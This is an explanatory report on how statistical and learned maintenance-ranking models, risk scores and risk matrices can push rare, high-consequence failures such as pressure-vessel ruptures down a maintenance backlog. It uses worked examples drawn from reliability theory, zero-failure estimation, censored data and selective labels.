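# How learned maintenance rankings can defer rare, high-consequence work

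## How maintenance work is ranked and where learned models enter

Operators of power grids, pipelines, process plants and railways find more maintenance work than their crews can do, so they have to rank it. A ranking model is a statistical model, fitted to records of past failures and repairs, whose output sets the order of the work. Such models tend to do best on common faults, because the records contain many examples of them. The records may contain no example of a rare severe failure, meaning one with a low yearly probability and very large consequences, such as deaths or the loss of a site. The work that prevents such a failure can then move down the list and stay there, although nobody chose to drop it.

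### From defect to work order

In its guidance, the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) defines an asset as any item of physical plant or equipment, and a failed asset as one that can no longer perform one or more of its intended functions. Most assets can fail in several ways, called failure modes. A pump, for example, may leak at the seal, seize at the bearing or crack at a weld. Each failure mode has its own probability, warning signs and cost.

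PNNL distinguishes four approaches to maintenance: repair after failure, service at fixed intervals, service when measurements show deterioration, and a deliberate mix of these known as reliability-centred maintenance. Studies that began in the airline industry, summarised by PNNL, found that fewer than 20% of failures are related to equipment age, which limits how many failures servicing at fixed intervals can prevent. In response, the industry moved towards measurement and prediction. PNNL expects a well-run predictive programme to "all but eliminate catastrophic equipment failures". This is possible only for failure modes that give a measurable warning, and only where someone takes the measurement.

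Maintenance work starts when an inspector, an operator or a sensor alarm flags a defect. Staff screen the report and open a work order, which names the asset and the job and usually gives a due date. Planners then arrange parts, permits and, for many jobs, an outage window, which is a period when the asset can be out of service. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) divides this process at nuclear plants into six phases. It puts the yearly cost of carrying out the work at $4.45 million per unit, and the cost of the other five phases (screening, scoping, planning, scheduling and post-execution) at about $13.9 million. These administrative phases cost about three times as much as the work itself, which helps explain why operators want to automate them.

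This process often produces poor records. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a month of real work orders from a rice-processing plant. The descriptions are short and full of abbreviations, comparable bearing and belt jobs are labeled "preventive" in some orders and "corrective" in others, and the cause of the failure is mostly missing. Anyone who trains a model on such records starts with the same gaps.

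The backlog is identified work that crews have not yet done. Definitions vary. PNNL, for example, counts only work past its required date. The *Maintenance Backlog Measurement, Interpretation and Management Guideline* from OEUK, the British offshore industry body, calls the lack of a common definition a longstanding barrier to reducing backlogs. Energy Voice, a trade news outlet, reported nearly 26,000 hours of outstanding safety-critical work on one North Sea platform, Forties Alpha, or about fourteen years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year.

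### Probability times consequence

The standard way to order a maintenance backlog is to multiply how likely each failure is by how bad it would be. When likelihood is measured as a probability over a given period and severity as a cost, rather than both being graded, the product is the expected loss for that period.

Suppose a pump seal has a 20% chance of leaking this year, and a leak would cost £10,000. The expected loss is 0.2 × £10,000 = £2,000. A weld on a nearby pressure vessel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, which would cost £50 million, so its expected loss is 0.0001 × £50 million = £5,000. The weld ranks first on this measure, even though the seal is 2,000 times more likely to fail.

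British energy networks apply this rule under regulation. Gas Distribution Networks' *Network Asset Risk Metric Reporting Methodology & Framework* (2026) defines an asset's risk value as the probability of failure times the consequence of failure in money, so that companies can compare different kinds of asset. The Energy Networks Association's *DNO CNAIM V3.0 Methodology Changes Explained* (2026) describes a similar method for electricity networks, which combine a health index, related to the probability of failure, with a criticality index that covers safety, the environment, network performance and repair cost.

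Methods based on expert judgement are more common than calculated ones, according to *Risk based inspection (RBI)* from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. A team typically grades likelihood and consequence as high, medium or low and plots the result on a matrix. Some oil and gas companies instead frequently set priorities by recent failures or running hours because better information is hard to bring together, according to *Using Asset Health Rankings to Improve Pipeline Maintenance Decisions* in Pipeline & Gas Journal.

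Estimates of both the likelihood and the consequences of failure can be wrong. HSE warns that accurate failure frequencies are often unavailable, so experts have to supply estimates, and it advises care where an assessment averages financial and safety consequences. It also describes a useful convention in which a team that lacks knowledge of the equipment or its condition raises the estimated likelihood of failure, which moves the item up the list. A learned model makes this adjustment only if its designers build it in.

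### Where learned models enter

The most established use of learned models is to predict which assets will fail. Sokolovsky, Merai and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Geospatial Machine Learning for Power-Line Asset Risk*, describe models of this kind at SA Power Networks, an electricity network company in South Australia. They matched five years of fault records to data on terrain, vegetation, lightning and the network itself, then trained one model on faults caused by vegetation and another on faults caused by lightning. The models estimate each asset's yearly probability of failure, which planners can use to target inspections and tree-cutting.

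Some details of that design matter for rare failures. The label, meaning the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, is only whether the asset had a fault of the given kind, so a fault that blew a fuse would count the same as one that started a fire. Where terrain, vegetation or lightning data are missing, the team fills in the average, which makes an asset with missing data look ordinary. This is the reverse of HSE's convention. The team converts a probability P over H years to a yearly probability with 1 − (1 − P)^(1/H), which assumes a constant failure rate; a 10% chance over five years becomes about 2.1% a year. The team did not set aside later years or separate regions for testing, and says its performance figures may be optimistic for that reason.

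Other operators already use predictions of this kind day to day. Enedis, which runs most of the French distribution grid, has a model that detects failing equipment from smart-meter voltage readings and puts urgent cases first. Staff handled more than 3,000 cases with it in two years, according to E.DSO's *Cartoline* (2025). Pacific Gas and Electric in California also uses machine-learned event probabilities to help prioritise work (PG&E, *RaDA Modeling Algorithms and Methodologies*, 2025). For water pipes, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, who have worked with more than 30 utilities, say that the top 20% of their ranking predicts 80% of failures (UTS, 2025). That is a good result for a maintenance budget, but it leaves one failure in five among the lower-ranked pipes, and the figure does not measure how severe those failures are.

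A model can also sort written defect reports by urgency. A typical US nuclear plant may receive 10,000 or more entries a year in its corrective action programme, from cracked sidewalks to potentially unsafe operating conditions, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor* (2023) from NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association. A team of specialists screens the entries to determine how important each condition is and what priority it gets. Idaho National Laboratory's software, *Models For Automated Screening Of Condition Report*, assists with this screening. This use seems to be at an earlier stage. Slides from Idaho National Laboratory (December 2024) on a classifier for "conditions adverse to quality" list formal deployment as a next step and include reports of degraded conditions, such as leaks, among the areas where the model needs refinement.

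The third use is to choose the schedule itself. *Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a theoretical framework that samples many possible futures for each asset's usage and remaining life, assigns each a probability, and raises the risk of failure as the remaining life runs out. The schedule can respond only to failure modes that the prediction of remaining life covers. In a simpler case, *Heterogeneous Variational Inference for Markov Degradation Hazard Models* (2026) fits a model that splits 280 pumps into a low-risk group of 204, due for inspection once a year, and a high-risk group of 76, due every quarter. The fit takes five minutes, so an operator could repeat it monthly. A full learned scheduler is a policy, usually trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward), that picks which asset to service at each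 step. Such schedulers appear to exist mainly in research, not in live operation.

Not every operator benefits from learned models. Sugar Land, Texas, tested whether machine learning could improve how it prioritizes pipes, using the data that most utilities already have. *Probing Hype Between Pipes* (Poudel and Surface, 2026) reports that traditional risk scores remained reliable with that data, and that better data might change the result.

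### Quiet deferral and recorded postponement

Putting work off is a normal part of maintenance. What matters is whether anybody decided to do it.

In a recorded postponement, an authorised person accepts the delay, assesses the risk of that particular job, and sets a new date. HSE explains that under British rules, pressure equipment must not run past its examination date unless the operator formally postpones the examination and notifies HSE. This is meant to stop less diligent operators from rewriting their inspection schemes whenever an examination is inconvenient. In *Deferred maintenance* (2021), Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, accepts short deferrals where the risk stays as low as reasonably practicable, and expects operators to track and assess every deferred job and do the riskiest first. HSE's *Electrical Power Systems* (2026) includes a pre-inspection request for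 an offshore operator's deferral procedure and its lists of backlog and deferred items.

In quiet deferral, work stays undone because it never reaches the top of the list, and there is no record of a decision to postpone it. This can happen without negligence. If a list holds 1,000 jobs, and each month crews finish 100 and 100 new ones arrive, a job ranked 600th gets done only if it moves up. It can wait for years if new jobs keep ranking above it, even though each month's selection looks reasonable on its own. A due date counters this because the job shows up as overdue once the date passes, but a risk score doesn't set a date.

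Quiet deferral happens without learned models too. Energy Voice, reporting on HSE inspections in the North Sea, described a platform where debris was repeatedly confirmed to be stuck in fire-water nozzles over eight months, yet nobody raised a risk assessment or a corrective work order. Pump work critical to a crane also went undone with no recorded deferral, although the operator had classed it as safety-critical. Similarly, HSE (2025) found that overdue inspections of hulls, tanks and moorings on floating production vessels were not visible within the overall safety-critical backlog. None of these accounts suggests that a ranking model was involved. They show that jobs can go unnoticed in a list that people maintain by hand, and a model that reorders thousands of jobs at a time creates more opportunities for this to happen.

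### One low position, three possible causes

A low place on the list can be correct. PNNL gives the example of a restroom ventilation fan, where waiting until it breaks is acceptable. In each row below, the weld ranks behind the seal, but for a quite different reason.

| Cause | True yearly chance that the weld fails | What the ranking uses | Weld's score | Seal's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound deferral | 1 in 1,000,000, after a good inspection | Correct probability × cost | £50 | £2,000 |
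| Wrong estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 × cost | £500 | £2,000 |
| Wrong objective | 1 in 10,000 | Correct probability, cost left out | 0.0001 | 0.2 |

Deferring work is sound when the estimates are right, the objective reflects what the operator and the public care about, and crews have better uses for their time. An estimate can be wrong even when the objective is right, perhaps because the records contain no failed welds. The objective is wrong when the ranking minimises something like the number of failures or the repair bill instead of the harm that matters.

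More inspections or better data can correct a wrong estimate, but not a wrong objective. A ranking by failure count would leave the weld at the bottom even if its probabilities were perfect. Whether the objective is wrong also depends on how people use a model. For example, the South Australian probabilities are a reasonable input if planners multiply them by a separate consequence for each asset, but ranking by the same probabilities alone would be the wrong objective.

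This classification also doesn't depend on the paperwork. Leaving the fan alone may be a quiet deferral and still be entirely sound. A manager can also sign a formal postponement that rests on a bad estimate, although the signing gives someone a chance to notice the problem.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Investigators have established a learned ranking as the cause of few, if any, documented accidents. This is weak reassurance, since the failures in question are rare by definition and operators have used these models for only a short time. With so few accidents to draw on, the case for concern rests on several kinds of partial evidence.

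Reliability theory and the arithmetic of risk scores can show that, given certain numbers, a severe failure will be missing from the records or low on the list, but not how often operators face those numbers. Experiments on prediction models and learned schedulers provide the best evidence on cause because they can vary the training data or the objective while holding the rest fixed, though a simulated plant leaves out much of a real one. Deployed rankings, above all those for California's power lines, show what companies do with the scores, but severe events are too few to prove such a ranking right or wrong. Accident investigations, such as the one that followed the 2025 fire at North Hyde substation in west London, can trace a single job from the first warning to the failure and establish whether anyone decided to put it off, but they usually concern organisations where people and ordinary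 software set the order.

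## Reliability theory: why the worst failures are missing from the data

Operators rarely have records of their most dangerous failures, partly because such failures are rare and partly because effective maintenance prevents them. The mathematician Howard Resnikoff made this argument in 1978. He also wrote the mathematical companion to *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), which the United Airlines maintenance specialists Nowlan and Heap produced for the US Department of Defense. The argument predates learned rankings by decades but applies directly to them, because a ranking model needs examples of whatever it is supposed to predict.

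### Resnikoff's argument

Reliabilityweb's *P-F Curve for Reliability*, an article for maintenance professionals, quotes the central passage. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A critical failure can kill people.
2. No organisation accepts a rate of deaths as the price of information.
3. A maintenance policy must therefore keep the expected number of deaths below one over the planned life of the equipment.
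4. Statistical planning needs many recorded failures of the kind in question.
5. Planners must therefore design the policy without data from the failures it is meant to prevent.

Resnikoff adds that information about critical failures, where an operator does have it, "is evidence of the failure of the maintenance program".

The fourth step is only implicit in the passage, but Nowlan and Heap state it outright. Plotting the chance of failure against age takes a lot of data, but operators have to act immediately after a serious failure. Their example is the Pratt & Whitney JT4 jet engine. About a year after it entered service, worn turbine blades caused two critical failures within three months. United Airlines began frequent inspections for loose blades and removed every engine that had them. The following year it started fitting redesigned blades, and about three years after the two failures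 it stopped the inspections. The record for that problem therefore contains only two critical failures, far too few to plot a curve.

Operators let minor failures happen because they cost little, so data on them pile up. Reliabilityweb's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)* gives the general rule that the more effective the maintenance, the less failure data there will be. A model trained on an ordinary maintenance log therefore learns mostly from failures that somebody decided were not worth preventing.

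The argument seems sound for a single operator with good maintenance, but it is easy to overstate. The third step is a standard that some operators don't meet, and their data does include failures. The conclusion also rules out only data from the failures themselves.

### What other sources of information can supply

Operators can pool their records to gather more cases, because Resnikoff's standard limits only the number of critical failures one organisation may expect over the life of its equipment. If 200 operators each expect 0.05 critical failures, they expect ten between them. According to Reliabilityweb, failure statistics can work for large numbers of identical items in nearly identical use, but large process plants usually own one or two assets of a type and keep modifying them. Operators also define failure differently. Nowlan and Heap describe how one airline might count an engine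 removed for loose blades as a failure, while another calls the removal precautionary and leaves it out. A model fitted to both airlines' records could estimate different risks when only their recording practices differ.

Laboratory tests let parts fail without hurting anyone. Tinga (2025), in *Practical Application of Predictive Maintenance*, describes a rig of motor-driven pumps on which researchers create bearing faults, misalignment and cavitation, so they know which fault produced which vibration. The rig can't show how often those faults arise in service or reveal a fault that nobody thought to include. Manufacturers also test critical parts to failure to set a safe-life limit, the age at which an operator must discard the part. According to Nowlan and Heap, manufacturers usually divide the average test life by a large arbitrary factor, sometimes 3 or 4, because testing is expensive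 and samples are small. The resulting limit includes a safety margin but doesn't provide a failure probability that a ranking could use.

Operators can also experiment on equipment in service. The Dutch Ministry of Defence is letting fuel injectors on a fleet of diesel engines run until they fail. Each engine has several injectors and spares are close by, so a failure does little harm. Tinga notes that the consequences of failure may be too severe to do this with critical systems. The method therefore works best for failures with minor consequences, so Resnikoff's problem remains.

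Near misses are a more promising source of data. The inspections found many loose JT4 blades, and each was evidence about a critical failure that hadn't happened yet. But nobody knows how many near misses would have become accidents, because once a mechanic removes the engine, there is no way to find out whether the blade would have separated, or when. Some failure modes also give no usable warning.

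Physical models can use known laws to make up for some missing examples. In one case that Tinga reports, researchers predicted corrosion damage from temperature and humidity with a model tuned on a few measurements of the real system. Under changing conditions, the model did much better than two purely statistical forecasts. Simulators can generate whole failure histories, but these include only the mechanisms their designers put in. Tinga estimates that researchers developed and tested about 95% of published prediction methods on artificial benchmark data, mainly because real histories that run to failure are scarce.

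These replies refute the strong reading of Resnikoff, that planners can know nothing in advance. Resnikoff is still right in a weaker sense, because an operator's own failure log, which many ranking models learn from, is a particularly poor source of information about critical failures.

### Consequence before frequency

Nowlan and Heap respond by considering a failure's consequences before its frequency. For each function of an item, analysts first ask whether the operating crew would notice its loss during normal duties. If so, they ask whether the failure could directly harm safety, and if it could not, whether it would disrupt operations. The answers sort failures into four classes.

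| Consequence class | Effect of the failure | What the method requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Could directly cause loss of the equipment and its occupants | A task that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, or else redesign |
| Operational | Disrupts planned operation and needs repair | A task only if it costs less than the disruption and repairs it prevents |
| Nonoperational | Needs repair, with no other loss | A task only if it costs less than the repairs it prevents |
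| Hidden | Has no immediate effect, but leaves the equipment exposed to a second failure | A task that keeps the function available, if necessary a regular check for failures that have already happened |

In the safety class, the failure rate does not affect the decision, because the aim is to prevent every failure, which would leave no data for calculating a rate. Analysts first look for an inspection that can catch deterioration in time. If there is none, they consider rework or replacement at a fixed age, and then a combination of tasks. If nothing reduces the risk enough, the item needs a redesign. Until then, the operator may have to restrict the equipment's use or withdraw it from service. The failure rate does matter in the two economic classes, where a rare failure usually does not justify the cost of preventing it.

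Hidden failures are a particular problem for rankings built on records because nobody reports them. A blocked fire-water nozzle, for example, has no noticeable effect until there is a fire. Nowlan and Heap illustrate the risk with two items that each have a 1% chance of failing on a flight. If both work at take-off, the chance that both fail on that flight is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If one has already failed unnoticed, the chance of losing both rises to 1 in 100, but the failure log is the same in both cases.

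Regular checks limit the time an item can spend in this state. Nowlan and Heap give the example of a hidden function that fails once every 2,000 hours on average and is checked every 500 hours. Its chance of surviving from one check to the next is e^(−500/2000), or about 78%. Availability therefore falls from 100% just after a check to 78% just before the next, and averages about 89%. If that is too low, crews have to check more often.

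When analysts don't know whether a failure could affect safety, the method requires them to assume that it could. They must also start with short inspection intervals, which they can lengthen as experience accumulates. This caution doesn't necessarily mean more maintenance overall. The initial programme for the Douglas DC-8 airliner, which followed traditional policies, scheduled overhauls for 339 items. Planners for the later DC-10 used a forerunner of Nowlan and Heap's method and scheduled overhauls for seven.

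The method determines which tasks the equipment needs and how often, on the assumption that crews will do them. But it has no rule for which of two overdue safety tasks in a backlog should come first. To choose, a planner still needs some estimate of probability, often for a failure that has never happened.

### Estimating a failure that has never happened

Suppose a network company owns 800 similar transformers and has had no transformer fire in five years, or 4,000 transformer-years. At least three defensible methods can convert this record into a yearly probability of fire per transformer.

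The raw rate is the number of fires divided by the transformer-years, or 0 ÷ 4,000 = 0. This describes the past correctly, but using it as a forecast implies that fires are impossible.

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible rates before anyone looks at the data, and uses the data to update it. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for analysts who want to assume little. For event rates, it effectively adds half an event to the count, so the average of the updated distribution is (0 + ½) ÷ 4,000 = 0.000125, or 1.25 in 10,000 a year.

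An upper bound asks how high the rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If each transformer has a probability p of catching fire in a year, independently of the others, the chance of no fire in n transformer-years is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With n = 4,000, p is about 7.5 in 10,000 a year. At any higher rate, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

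To see how the choice affects a ranking, suppose a transformer fire would cost £20 million and one job per transformer would remove the risk. The job is ranked against the pump seal from the earlier example, with an expected loss of £2,000, and a circuit breaker, with an expected loss of £8,000.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of fire | Expected loss | Rank among the three jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0 | £0 | Last |
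| Jeffreys mean | 1.25 in 10,000 | £2,500 | Second |
| 95% upper bound | 7.5 in 10,000 | £15,000 | First |

Each row has the same transformer, record and objective. Changing only the treatment of zero moves the job from the bottom of the list to the top.

The raw rate is the hardest to defend. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the company would expect 0.4 fires in five years and would have about a 67% chance of seeing none, so a clean record is the most likely result even when the danger is real. A raw rate of zero also removes the cost of a fire from the calculation, so the job would still come last if a fire cost £20 billion.

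Using the upper bound for every job causes a different problem, because crews would end up prioritising the equipment the company knows least about. Eight transformers of a new type with five years without a failure provide only 40 transformer-years of data, so their upper bound is 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5% a year, and the expected loss is £1.5 million each. A lack of data may justify an inspection, but it is weak evidence of danger.

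The Jeffreys mean is a more natural input to an expected-loss calculation, but with zero events it depends heavily on the prior. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, adds one event to the count where the Jeffreys prior adds half, and so doubles the estimate to 2.5 in 10,000. A prior based on similar equipment elsewhere would usually be better than either. EPRI's *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance* (2002), a guide for nuclear plant staff, covers generic data and how to update a prior with new failures, and has a separate section on what to do with no data.

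To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 transformer-years without a fire, which would take its 800 transformers 375 years. All three estimates also give every transformer the same rate, so they can't show which of the 800 to inspect first. The record covers only transformers that crews have been maintaining, so it can't show the rate after years of deferral, which could be much higher.

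### Records that end before the failure

When an operator replaces a part before it fails, the operator knows that the part lasted at least until its removal, but not when it would have failed. Statisticians call such a record censored. In Nowlan and Heap's figures for a turbine engine with a compulsory overhaul at 2,000 hours, a million hours of operation would send about 718 engines to the workshop, 416 because they had failed and 302 because they had reached the limit. The age at failure is unknown for those 302, or 42% of the total. Safe-life limits on critical parts are meant to remove every part before it fails, which would leave every record censored.

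Censoring distorts failure data most when crews replace the parts that look worst. Suppose 20 of 100 bearings vibrate heavily. Left alone for a year, 10 of those 20 would fail, and so would 4 of the 80 quiet ones. Crews replace 18 of the heavily vibrating bearings before they fail, and one of the remaining two fails. The log shows one failure among 20 heavily vibrating bearings and four among 80 quiet ones, which is 5% in each group. A model trained only on "failed" and "not failed" would give vibration no weight, although heavy vibration multiplies the risk by ten. If managers used that model to decide which bearings to replace, they would stop making the replacements that had prevented failures.

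Survival analysis, a family of methods for times to an event, is a partial remedy because it records a replaced part as having lasted at least so many hours instead of as a success. Such incomplete lifetimes are called censored data, and the National Research Council's *Reliability Issues for DOD Systems* (2002) lists their treatment among the areas where reliability methods had recently advanced. The standard versions assume that, once the model has accounted for the recorded data, a part's removal gives no further information about how soon it would have failed. That assumption is wrong if a mechanic replaced the bearing because it sounded wrong and never wrote that down. Tinga recommends that experts examine parts after preventive replacement to see whether the replacement came just in time or far too early. This recovers some of the lost label but gives the same staff more work.

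### Labels only where crews look

Many defects become visible only when someone inspects for them. If a ranking determines what gets inspected, it also determines which labels the next version of the model will have. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their leading example, bail, a court can learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the records can't show what the jailed defendants would have done. Judges may also act on things the records leave out. Similarly, inspectors may pick welds that look odd, and the welds they skip then differ from the inspected ones in ways the data don't capture.

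The error can sustain itself. Suppose an operator has 500 welds on an older pipeline and 500 on a newer one, and crews can inspect 100 a year. Past inspections found 12 cracks in 200 welds on the older line, or 6%. On the newer line, crews have inspected only 20 welds and found no cracks. Adding half an event, as before, gives the newer line a score of ½ ÷ 20 = 2.5%. In fact, 10% of the newer welds have cracks, but a sample of 20 would miss them all about one time in eight. Ten more welds on the newer line crack each year.

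The ranking puts every older weld above every newer one. Each year, crews inspect another 100 older welds, and find and repair about six cracks. The operator then retrains the model on the results.

| End of year | Cracks predicted and found, older line | Score for newer line | Score if "not inspected" counts as "sound" | Cracked welds on newer line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2.5% | 2.5% | 50 |
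| 1 | 6 and 6 | 2.5% | 0.10% | 60 |
| 2 | 6 and 6 | 2.5% | 0.05% | 70 |
| 3 | 6 and 6 | 2.5% | 0.03% | 80 |

After three years, crews have inspected every weld on the older line but still only 20 on the newer one. In the third year, they would have found about 14 cracks if they had done the same 100 inspections on the newer line. The model still looks accurate, because it predicted six cracks a year and crews found six.

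The fourth column shows a worse version that is easy to create by accident. Many maintenance databases list defects but don't show which items went uninspected, so anyone who trains a model on them may treat a blank as a sound weld. Each year without inspection then adds 500 apparent successes for the newer line, and its score falls from 2.5% to 0.03% while the number of cracks rises from 50 to 80.

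This loop affects hidden defects, such as cracks and blocked nozzles, but not failures that are noticed without an inspection. A leaking seal is noticed wherever it ranks, so the model gets the label and can correct its score. A hidden defect produces no label until someone inspects the part or it fails. Unless crews also inspect some low-ranked welds at random, the first new label from the newer line may be a rupture.

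## The arithmetic of risk scores: how a severe failure ends up low on the list

Even when an operator has some estimate of the risk of a severe failure, where that failure ranks on the list depends on how the estimate is converted into a score. Two example jobs illustrate the usual methods. A pump seal has a 0.30 chance of failing in a year, with a loss of £20,000 if it does, so its expected annual loss is £6,000. A pressure vessel with a thinning wall has a true chance of failing in a year of 1 in 1,000, with a loss of £200 million if it does, so its expected annual loss is £200,000. Renewing the seal costs £2,000, and repairing the vessel costs £400,000.

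| Method | Seal | Vessel | First on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, true probabilities | £6,000 | £200,000 | Vessel |
| Expected loss, vessel estimated at 1 in 100,000 | £6,000 | £2,000 | Seal |
| Risk priority number | 96 | 50 | Seal |
| Three-by-three risk matrix | Medium | Medium | Tie |
| Risk removed per pound, true probabilities | 3 | 0.5 | Seal |

The vessel comes first in only one row, and only the second row contains a wrong probability.

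### How wrong the estimate has to be

The two jobs change places when the vessel's estimated probability times £200 million equals £6,000. That happens at 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000, which is about 33 times lower than the true figure. This matches the ratio of the two jobs' true expected losses. In any pair, the job with the higher true expected loss stays ahead until its probability is underestimated by a factor larger than the ratio of the two expected losses.

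An error in the seal's probability could not by itself put the seal above the vessel. Even if the model treated a leak as certain, the seal would score £20,000, a tenth of the vessel's true score. A probability of 0.30 can be at most 3.3 times too low, whereas one near zero can be wrong by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

A 33-fold error is easy to make. Suppose a company has 10,000 vessels, of which ten are thinning and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, while the rest have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Without wall-thickness readings, a model can do no better than give every vessel the fleet average, about 1.1 in 100,000. That estimate is correct for the fleet as a whole but about 90 times too low for the ten thinning vessels.

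The cost estimate can also be wrong. If the software caps every loss at £20 million, the vessel's expected loss falls to £20,000, and a further underestimate by a factor of 3.3 is enough to rank it below the seal. Average costs are especially hard to estimate when a few extreme events account for most of the total.

British energy networks already score assets by expected loss, which Ofgem (2025), the energy regulator, calls "monetised risk". According to *Modifications to RIIO-2 Network Asset Risk Metric (NARM) Methodologies* (2026), Ofgem uses this metric to estimate the benefit of companies' work and to set and assess their risk targets. A failure probability that is too low would therefore reduce the credit a company gets for dealing with the asset, as well as the asset's priority.

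### Risk priority numbers

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product or process can fail and scores each from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means checks are unlikely to catch the problem. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number. The seal might get 4 × 8 × 3 = 96 and the vessel 10 × 1 × 5 = 50. The team has judged both correctly, giving the vessel the highest severity and the lowest occurrence, but the seal still ranks first by almost two to one.

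These scores are ordinal, so they give an order but not a distance. A severity of 10 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily 2.5 times worse, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. The vessel's failure would cost 10,000 times as much as the seal's, while the seal's is 300 times as likely, but the scores shrink these ratios to 2.5 and 8. Because the severity ratio shrinks far more, the vessel ranks below the seal even though its expected cost is higher.

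The result is arbitrary, because an ordinal scale stays equally valid if someone changes the numbers but keeps their order. If the seal's severity grade were labelled 2 instead of 4, and the lower grades had smaller labels, the seal's number would be 48 and the vessel would come first. Adding the logarithms of probability and cost avoids this problem, because it gives the same order as multiplying the original values.

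*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) lists further faults, including gaps in the scale, very different failures that share a number, and uneven sensitivity to small changes. The highest possible number is 1,000, for example, and the next is 900. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, describes two failures that both score 240. One rarely gets past the checks but can kill a customer, and the other usually gets past them and causes minor annoyance. Raising the vessel's occurrence by one point, from 1 to 2, would double its number to 100 and put it ahead of the seal.

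The detection score causes a problem in a maintenance backlog. The vessel's score of 5 presumably depends on somebody measuring the wall from time to time. If that measurement is the job waiting in the queue, nobody is doing it while the job waits. With a detection score of 10, the vessel would score 100 overall and come first, so the team would be giving the inspection a low priority because they assumed it would happen.

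Engineers have known about the severity problem for some time. According to Quality Digest, older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. A newer handbook from the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, replaces this number with an "action priority" table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The engineering standards body SAE International (2021) introduced the same method in its own standard. This is an improvement for the vessel, but it doesn't settle the order among failures that all have a severity of 10, and a team or model can still lower a failure's priority by scoring its occurrence too low.

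### Risk matrices and Cox's critique

Each cell of a risk matrix carries a priority such as low, medium or high. The seal has a high likelihood and a low consequence, while the vessel has a low likelihood and a high consequence, so both are medium on a typical symmetrical matrix. The 33-fold difference no longer affects their order, which then depends on something else, such as the age of the work order or how easy the job is to plan.

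The best-known critique of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk researcher Louis Anthony Cox. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, summarises its main results. Matrices can unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give the same rating to very different risks, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, they can do worse than choosing at random.

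*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains the example behind that last result. Cox used a two-by-two matrix and assumed that frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, with low and high divided at 0.5, and the constant is 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.7 then has frequency 0.05 and a risk of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, four times as much, but the matrix rates it low. Every medium hazard that fits this equation carries less risk than every low one.

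In this example the matrix overrates the rare, severe hazard. Cox's result shows that matrices can be unreliable for the mix of hazards most operators have, but it doesn't show that they always rank severe failures too low.

A second part of the critique bears more directly on rare failures. According to Eight to Late (2009), a project management blog, Cox proposed a minimum condition for risk matrices called weak consistency, which requires everything in the top category to carry more risk than anything in the bottom category. The lowest likelihood grade normally starts at zero, so it includes failures whose expected loss is almost nothing, however severe they are. A matrix that meets the condition therefore can't give its top rating to any failure in that grade. An operator who colours the "very unlikely but catastrophic" corner red breaks Cox's rule, but may have good reasons for doing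 so.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the critique on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, the condition under which Cox expected matrices to perform poorly. The matrix separated low from medium risks correctly for the real data, but risks within the low category spanned a 1,000-fold range. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding invented hazards that fitted the correlation. They conclude that the problem is real but was limited in this case.

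Oil and gas companies seem to have had more trouble with risk matrices. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (Journal of Petroleum Technology, 2014) summarises a review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of 30 papers that recommend and demonstrate matrices. In most of the papers, the colours were inconsistent, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Small changes in the boundaries between grades could greatly change the ranking. A matrix with a top grade for losses above $20 million would give a loss just over that amount the same grade as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout. The reviewers found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions.

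Practitioners reply that competent teams don't use risk matrices this way. Julian Talbot objects that Cox's paper studies matrices with poorly defined scales, and he values matrices for getting timely results in a risk workshop. Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose dropping them, since building one can start a useful discussion about what could go wrong, but they want the results to inform decisions, not drive them. They describe a partial fix from drinking-water safety plans in Alberta, Canada, where the scheme gives each grade a number and calculates the risk before placing it in a cell.

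This defence is reasonable when a dozen people are discussing twenty hazards, but much weaker when software sorts 5,000 work orders by the colour of their cell, because the matrix's usefulness came from the discussion.

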